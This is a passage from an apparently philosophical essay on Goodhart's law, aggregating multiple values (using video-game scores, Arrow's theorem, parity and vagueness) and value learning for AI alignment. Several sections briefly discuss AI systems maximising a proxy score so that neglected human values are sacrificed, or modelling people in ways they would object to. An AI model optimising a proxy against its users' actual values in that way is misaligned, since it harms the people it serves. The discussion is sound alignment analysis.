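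Turner denies that an agent with slightly wrong values must search for the extreme cases where the errors matter most. If he is right, neither humans nor AI systems need perfect values to be safe with some power. He also stresses that an AI system trained with a score doesn't necessarily care about the score, though training still selects for whatever raises it. The original argument still applies to any system that does maximise a score, so it remains a reason to be wary of building AI that way.

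Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, keeps the maximiser but changes what it maximises. His post *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) argues that the damage depends on whether value has diminishing returns and whether the optimiser accounts for its own uncertainty. Suppose people care about only one of two things, X or Y, and an AI system with 100 units of resources assigns a 60 per cent probability to X and 40 per cent to Y.

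| How value grows with resources | Best plan | Result if people care about X | Result if people care about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 to X, 0 to Y | 100% of the maximum | 0% |
| As the square root | 69 to X, 31 to Y | 83% | 55% |

In the second case, the system spreads its resources without anyone telling it to be cautious, because the first few units of Y are worth much more than the last few units of X. Armstrong's point therefore undermines the assumption that an optimiser will sacrifice one component completely for a little more of another.

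Armstrong's remedy only works if the system is realistically uncertain. If the system assigned a 1 per cent chance to people caring about Y, it would devote about 0.01 units to Y, and people who did care about Y would get 1 per cent of what was possible. If it had never considered Y, those people would get nothing. Yudkowsky's boredom example is a case of this, since the designers have left the value out altogether. The remedy also does less for people whose values really are linear.

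### Compromise between different values

Most of these disasters also depend on one set of values controlling everything. Forethought describes how groups with different values might share the future instead. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a utilitarian minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

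Trade works well here because one group's needs are easy to satisfy. Trade is harder when both groups always want more resources. If each controls half the resources, each gets about half of what it could have had with all of them, unless they can find something that both value. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. If such beings are 80 per cent as good as the ideal on each view, both groups get 80 per cent instead of 50.

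Groups with similar values may have less to gain from trading with each other than groups with different values. Two groups that worship different gods both want people to spend their time in worship, but nobody can devote their whole life to both gods. Either group might find it easier to reach an agreement with environmentalists, who want something else. This makes Carlsmith's problem worse in one respect, because the utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure may have little to offer each other.

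Compromise also creates an opportunity for threats. If one group cares about animal suffering and another doesn't, the second could threaten to cause a lot of it unless the first hands over resources. Even rare threats could do great harm if people carry them out. Suppose 99 per cent of resources go to good things and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones, the total value is slightly negative.

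If some groups carry out threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a mostly great future only on views where good and bad offset each other before the limit applies and bad things don't weigh too heavily. If people can prevent threats, they are more optimistic on every view except the linear ones. They say they haven't studied threats in much depth, and they don't know whether a legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable.

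Even without threats, compromise can only protect values that at least one of the parties holds. If a few people or AI systems have all the power and none of them minds endless repetition, none of them will bargain for variety.

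## Whether a true overall rating exists

People with different values can sometimes strike a bargain without deciding who is right. Whether anyone is right is a separate question, and easier to examine with video games than with the future of the universe. In the catalogue of seven games, two players who agree on every score can still disagree about whether A or D is better overall, because A rates higher than D if graphics get more than about 43 per cent of the weight. Philosophers have several accounts of whether either player is right, and why.

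### One correct weighting

A *realist* about overall value thinks that one weighting is correct, whether or not anybody knows it. The way people talk about quality supports this view. Someone who came to admire *Fallout: New Vegas* years after its release will often say that they had underrated it, as if there had been a right answer. Not knowing the correct weighting is also a poor reason to deny that it exists. A definite number of people played chess on any particular day in 1900, even though nobody knows what that number was.

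A realist still has to explain what makes a weighting correct. For art, the best-known answer comes from David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume's standard is the joint verdict of ideal critics, who have good sense, a delicate palate, long practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. Hume tells a story in which two men taste a cask of wine. Both find it good, but one objects to a hint of leather and the other to a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap.

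The key found in the barrel is good evidence that some people judge components better than others, but it doesn't show how much a hint of leather should count against a wine. Hume accepted that equally good critics may differ because of their temperament or the customs of their time, and that we then can't find a common standard. He wrote that a reader may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. Ideal critics could therefore agree on every score in the catalogue and still disagree about A and D.

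### A rating for a person or a purpose

A relativist would say that A is the best game for one player and D for the other, and that "best" means little until we know for whom. This explains how two careful people can disagree without either being mistaken. It also fits the ratings people find most useful. The American dairy indexes, for example, give fertility more weight for grazing herds, and no farmer needs to know which bull is best independently of any farm.

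However, relativism implies that the players don't really disagree. If one means "A suits me best" and the other means "D suits me best", they are both right and have nothing to argue about. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, discuss linguists who try to preserve the disagreement by treating it as a *faultless disagreement*, in which two people really disagree but neither says anything false. Some of these linguists attribute it to people combining components differently. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think vagueness explains the same cases.

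Relativism also makes it hard to criticise anyone's weighting. A player who judges games entirely by their menu fonts seems to have a bad standard, but a relativist can only call it unusual.

### Vague comparisons

D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that comparisons can be vague in the way "bald" is vague, since no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Suppose Bill has very healthy muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Imagine a long series of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but nobody can point to the Suzy at which this changes.

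They explain the blurred boundary by saying that several ways of combining the components are acceptable. Suppose any weight on graphics from 30 to 50 per cent is acceptable for games, with the rest shared equally. D beats E under all these weightings, so D is definitely better than E. A beats D under some and loses under others, so it is indefinite which of them is better. But under every acceptable weighting, one of the two is at least as good as the other. On this view the ranking has no gaps, though it is unsettled which ranking is right. We would expect roughly this if people learn "good game" as they learn "happy", from easy examples that leave the weighting open.

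The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that hard comparisons are generally a matter of vagueness. Suppose we improve one game little by little and compare it with another that stays the same. Suppose also that there is a zone in the middle where neither game is better and they aren't equal. The edges of this zone would presumably be vague. At the upper edge, it would be false that the unchanged game is better, but not false that the improved one is. By Broome's *collapsing principle*, the improved game is then better, so the edge is sharp after all. The zone must therefore either have perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or be vague throughout. The argument depends on the collapsing principle, and critics have offered counterexamples to it.

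### On a par, or incomparable

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this fourth relation being *on a par*. The first step in her case is the small-improvement argument, which the blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out roughly as follows:

1. Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo in creative genius.
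2. A slightly improved Mozart would be better than the real one.
3. The improved Mozart would still not be better than Michelangelo.

If the two artists were exactly equal, any improvement to Mozart would put him ahead of Michelangelo. Some improvements don't, so the two aren't equal, and by the first premise neither is better.

The argument applies to games too. A and C both average 7.7, and a player may be unable to say that either is better. Suppose an update raises A's story score from 7 to 7.1. A is now better than it was, but the player probably still can't say that it is better than C.

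Joseph Raz and others conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang has a second argument that they are comparable. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. We could improve Talentlessi's music in tiny steps until it was as good as Mozart's. Chang assumes that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, Michelangelo is comparable with every composer in the series, including Mozart.

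This argument looks a lot like the one that losing a single hair never makes anyone bald, and Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether it has the same flaw. *Parity and Comparability* raises a different worry, that the assumption about small changes may beg the question, since someone who believes in incomparability will expect one of those changes to produce it.

Someone who thinks the comparison is vague can also resist the first argument. Under any exact weighting that gives story some weight, at least one of its three premises is false. With equal weights, A and C tie before the update, and A leads by 7.70 to 7.67 after it. If graphics get 30 per cent of the weight and the other components share the rest equally, C leads before the update and still leads after it, by 7.75 to about 7.59. Each premise sounds right because we don't have one exact weighting in mind.

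Chang replies that hard comparisons don't feel like borderline cases of baldness. We can call a borderline man bald by convention and lose nothing, but someone choosing between two careers can't settle the matter by deciding how to use the word "better". This describes fairly how such choices feel, though the feeling that more is at stake could come from the importance of the choice.

Philosophers also disagree about whether parity differs from incomparability in practice. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that the distinction affects what we can rationally choose. Critics reply that the difficulty is the same under either name, because neither option is better than the other and the two are not equally good.

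We can't ignore the components on which two things fail to compare. Hedden and Muñoz show why in *Dimensions of value* (2023), using an example about three people's welfare that also applies to games. Suppose each component comes in two styles, X and Y, and neither style is better than or equal to the other. X+ is slightly better than X but still doesn't compare with Y.

| Game | Graphics | Gameplay | Story |
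|---|---|---|---|
| P | Y | X | X+ |
| Q | X+ | Y | X |
| R | X | X+ | Y |

Game P has a better story than game Q, Q has better graphics than game R, and R has better gameplay than P. Each pair is incomparable on every other component. If we ignored the incomparable components, the games would be ranked in a cycle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, and R better than P. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that incomparability on one component can count in favour of incomparability overall.

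### An empty question

Perhaps nothing is left to discover once we know every component of both games. Derek Parfit imagined a club that stops meeting and some years later starts again with the same name and rules. We could know all this and still ask whether it is the same club, but Parfit thought the question was empty because both answers describe the same facts. The question of which game is really better may be empty in the same way.

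One difficulty with calling an overall rating empty because it has several parts is that a graphics score would be empty too, since graphics include detail, animation and art style. People also need overall comparisons in order to act. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, accept that judgements about one component at a time are sometimes enough, but we often want to know which policy is best overall. Some overall comparisons also don't seem empty. D is better than E on every component, and it would be strange to say that there is no fact about which is the better game.

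### Arrow's theorem with components as voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem also applies to components. We can treat each component as a voter, with the order of the games on that component as its ballot. D'Ambrosio and Hedden give the conditions for this version, which in terms of games are:

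- **Order only:** the method uses the order of the games on each component, and ignores how far apart they are.
- **Complete ranking:** it ranks all the games from best to worst, possibly with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
- **Any scores:** it works whatever order the games have on each component.
- **Unanimity:** a game that is better on every component ranks higher.
- **Independence:** the ranking of two games depends only on how those two compare on each component, and other games make no difference.
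- **No dictator:** no single component settles the ranking of every pair of games that differ on it.

With at least three games and a finite number of components, no method meets all six conditions. For instance, ranking one game above another when it wins on more components fails on the catalogue. A beats B on graphics and story, B beats C on graphics and gameplay, and C beats A on gameplay and story, so the three form a cycle.

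We could instead give each game points for its place on each component, with 3 for first, 2 for second and 1 for third. A, B and C then have 6 points each. But suppose an update to C lowers its gameplay score from 7 to 5. A rises to 7 points and B stays at 6, so A now ranks above B although neither game has changed, which violates independence.

The same three games also show how the general proof works. Unanimity and the other conditions imply that some pair of components must always get its way when the two agree. Suppose that pair is graphics and gameplay. Both favour B over C, so B ranks above C. The method must also place A somewhere:

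- If A ranks above C, graphics has overruled both gameplay and story, which favour C.
- If A doesn't rank above C, it must rank below B. Gameplay has then overruled both graphics and story, which favour A.

Either way, the overall rating follows one component against the other two. Independence means that it will do so again whenever each component orders those two games as it does here. A further step, using other possible scores, extends this to every pair of games and makes that component a dictator.

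A review site has to combine critics as well as components. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* extends Arrow's theorem to this case. Even if every critic has an ideal level of each component and likes a game less the further it is from that level, conditions like Arrow's still make one component dominant.

### What it costs to use scores

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* repeats a remark that the theorem is about "trying to do too much with too little information". A plain average uses more information, because it treats a point of graphics as worth the same as a point of story. Once differences on separate components can be compared in this way, a weighted average can meet all of Arrow's remaining conditions.

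The scores must then show how far apart the games are, as well as their order. If a reviewer raises B's gameplay from 10 to 13, the order of the games on gameplay stays the same, but B's average rises from 7.3 to 8.3 and it overtakes D. Anyone who uses averages must therefore be able to compare the size of B's lead in gameplay with the size of D's lead in story. Hedden and Nebel doubt that such comparisons usually make sense. Voters' gains are at least all gains in welfare, but it seems meaningless to ask whether a person's knowledge is greater than their pleasure.

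Multiplying the scores avoids the need for a common unit. The products are 420 for A and C, 350 for B and 512 for D. If reviewers start marking gameplay out of 20, every product doubles and the order stays the same, whereas adding the new scores would tie B with D. But multiplication requires each scale to have a true zero, and it gives a puzzle game with no story an overall score of 0.

Neither method determines how much each component should count. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that infinitely many weighted averages and infinitely many weighted products meet the conditions. They see this as a reason to think that overall comparisons are vague. Comparable scores avoid Arrow's theorem, but they don't settle which of the two players is better overall.

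Some components may allow only an order, while others have proper scales. We can measure how smoothly a game runs in frames per second, but perhaps we can only rank stories. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya covers such mixtures without requiring that the method use only order. It shows that, under conditions similar to Arrow's and with no way of comparing different kinds of component, one kind alone determines the overall result, and the others don't even break ties.

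Hedden and Nebel think this result depends on confusing two kinds of change. If every number for length doubles, either the objects have become twice as long or someone has switched from inches to half-inches. A ranking shouldn't depend on the choice of unit, but it may well depend on real changes in size. The theorem uses only numbers, so it treats the two changes alike. If we replace the numbers with the quantities they stand for, there is much less reason to accept the theorem's condition about changes of scale. Their reply also works against Arrow's theorem, but it only removes an obstacle to overall rankings. They don't propose a particular way of combining components.

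We could also give up the complete ranking, and say that one game is better than another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A, B, C and D would then all be better than E, but none of the four would be better than another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this leaves far too many pairs of games unranked. For example, a game with scores of 10, 10 and 9 wouldn't count as better than one with 1, 1 and 10.

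Chang rejects even Unanimity, which looks like the safest of the conditions. A murder-mystery epilogue might improve *Pride and Prejudice* in one respect but make it a worse novel, because it upsets the balance of the whole. Hedden and Muñoz reply that balance is then another component. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If balance is minus twice the difference between a life's two scores, the lives score 0 and −100 on balance, so the second is no longer at least as good as the first in every respect.

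This reply is plausible, but it makes the list of components partly a matter of theory. The weights could also depend on the type of game, since story seems to matter more in a role-playing game than in a racing game. Genre isn't a merit, so we can't add it to the list. Hedden and Muñoz discuss a similar case in which simplicity counts for more in physics than in ecology, and suggest looking for deeper components that would explain the difference. They treat the idea that the components alone determine overall value as a working hypothesis.

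### Whether people have true values

We have assumed so far that each player has a definite weighting of their own. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner denies that people have anything so definite. The series is about *value learning*, in which AI systems try to learn what people value.

Steiner starts from the fact that a person is a physical system. To work out what someone wants, an observer has to choose a simplified model of them, which treats some behaviour as evidence of their values and the rest as error, habit or addiction. Different models can fit the same facts equally well but imply different values for the same person. Steiner thinks several of these models may be acceptable, so we shouldn't treat their disagreement as uncertainty about which one is true.

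For example, a player might spend most evenings on games with excellent gameplay, but say that story matters most and regret the hours spent on everything else. A model based on playing time might give gameplay 60 per cent of the weight, which puts B first in the catalogue, while one based on what the player says might give story 60 per cent, which puts C first. Even with a complete record of the player's behaviour and brain, we might not know which model to use.

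*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that supports part of this. A perfectly rational person who wants something behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably rule out the second description, so we need something other than behaviour to do so, such as our assumptions about what people are like.

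Steiner contrasts two versions of Goodhart's law. In "Absolute Goodhart", people have True Values and a proxy departs from them. In "Relative Goodhart", there are no True Values, and we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. The two versions look the same in easy cases. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they collect, and the dolphins learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces, then on any sensible model of the trainers, they wanted a clean pool.

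In harder cases, Steiner worries that an AI system might model people in a way they would object to, or settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike. The system might also push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner doesn't think that finding the right model would reveal a wonderful future in such states.

It isn't clear that rejecting the idea of True Values makes AI systems any safer. Arguments based on Goodhart's law often assume that a correct target exists and show that an optimiser can still miss it. If having a correct target is the best case, having none makes the problem worse, because designers must also decide which reading of people's values to use. A critic could add that Steiner mostly shows how hard it is to infer a person's values, which doesn't prove that the person has none.

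The first reply is right that the danger remains. An optimiser that follows one acceptable reading of our values to an extreme may still produce something terrible according to all the others. But the first reply omits an advantage of Steiner's view. If many readings are acceptable, an AI system doesn't have to find a single correct one, and only has to land somewhere in what Steiner calls a "fuzzy blob". That is easier, provided the system stays where the acceptable readings roughly agree. Steiner would use people's preferences about how they want to be modelled to help settle the rest. An AI system would have to infer those preferences too, and Steiner accepts that this is circular.

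### When we can say that optimising made things worse

We don't need to settle any of this to criticise the imaginary studio that maximised its game's graphics. The balanced game scores 6 on all three components, and the maximised game scores 10 for graphics and 2 for each of the others. If graphics have weight w, the balanced game rates 6 and the maximised one rates:

10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

This is less than 6 whenever w is less than one half, so everyone who gives graphics less than half the weight agrees that the game got worse, however they divide the remaining weight between gameplay and story.

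A realist can accept this conclusion without knowing the correct weighting, as long as that weighting gives graphics less than half. A relativist can say the game got worse for every player in that group. Someone who thinks "better" is vague can say the game definitely got worse if every acceptable weighting gives graphics less than half. The same applies to Steiner's competing models of a single player. The conclusion doesn't depend much on adding the scores either. If we multiply them instead, using the weights as exponents, the maximised game is worse for anyone who gives graphics less than about 68 per cent of the weight.

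Neth reaches a similar conclusion about his balance conditions for when maximising a proxy does harm. He asks how much we can change the measure of overall value without affecting whether each condition holds.

| Condition | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|
| Compactness | the relative sizes of differences in value |
| Actual Balance | the order of the options, which may be incomplete |
| Minimal Balance | which options are best |

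Compactness, the condition Neth rejects, is preserved only under changes of unit and zero point, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Actual Balance is preserved under any change that keeps the options in the same order. Minimal Balance is preserved even if all the options below the top are reordered.

Minimal Balance requires the best game the studio can afford to score above the minimum of 2 on gameplay or story. This condition holds for anyone who gives graphics less than about 71 per cent of the weight. These players have different favourites, but the game with the highest possible graphics score would disappoint all of them.

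Actual Balance can hold even when people disagree about many comparisons. The critics on a panel might each give graphics between 20 and 45 per cent of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other components. If we count one game as better than another only when the whole panel agrees, A and D are unranked. Yet all the critics prefer the studio's balanced game to every game it could afford to make with gameplay at its minimum. Even the critic who cares most about graphics would rate the best of those at only about 5.9. So if the studio maximised any combination of graphics and story, it would make a game that the whole panel considers worse than the balanced one.

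We can't tell from an ordering alone how much worse the game got. Neth's measures of proxy loss require a numerical scale, and so does deciding whether the neglected components would be worth measuring.

The panel also has to be reasonable. A critic who gives graphics 60 per cent of the weight would prefer the maximised game, and leaving that critic out is itself a judgement about value. Few people will mind if the panel excludes critics who judge games by their fonts, but it is harder to justify excluding someone who plays mainly to explore beautiful places.

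Even with a reasonable panel, the method does not rank two options on the frontier if the panel's members disagree about which is better. In the table, the studio starts with the balanced game and spends the same budget each time.

| New graphics score | New gameplay and story scores, each | Worse for anyone who gives graphics less than |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.4 | 36% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 40% |
| 9 | 3.7 | 44% |
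| 10 | 2.0 | 50% |

The further the studio goes, the more people agree that the game has got worse. They disagree much more about the first step. A player who gives graphics 30 per cent of the weight thinks it makes the game slightly worse, and a player who gives them 40 per cent thinks it makes the game slightly better. If both divide the rest equally, no affordable change to the balanced game would please them both. A realist would say that at least one player has the wrong weighting, but more accurate scores for graphics, gameplay and story wouldn't show which.
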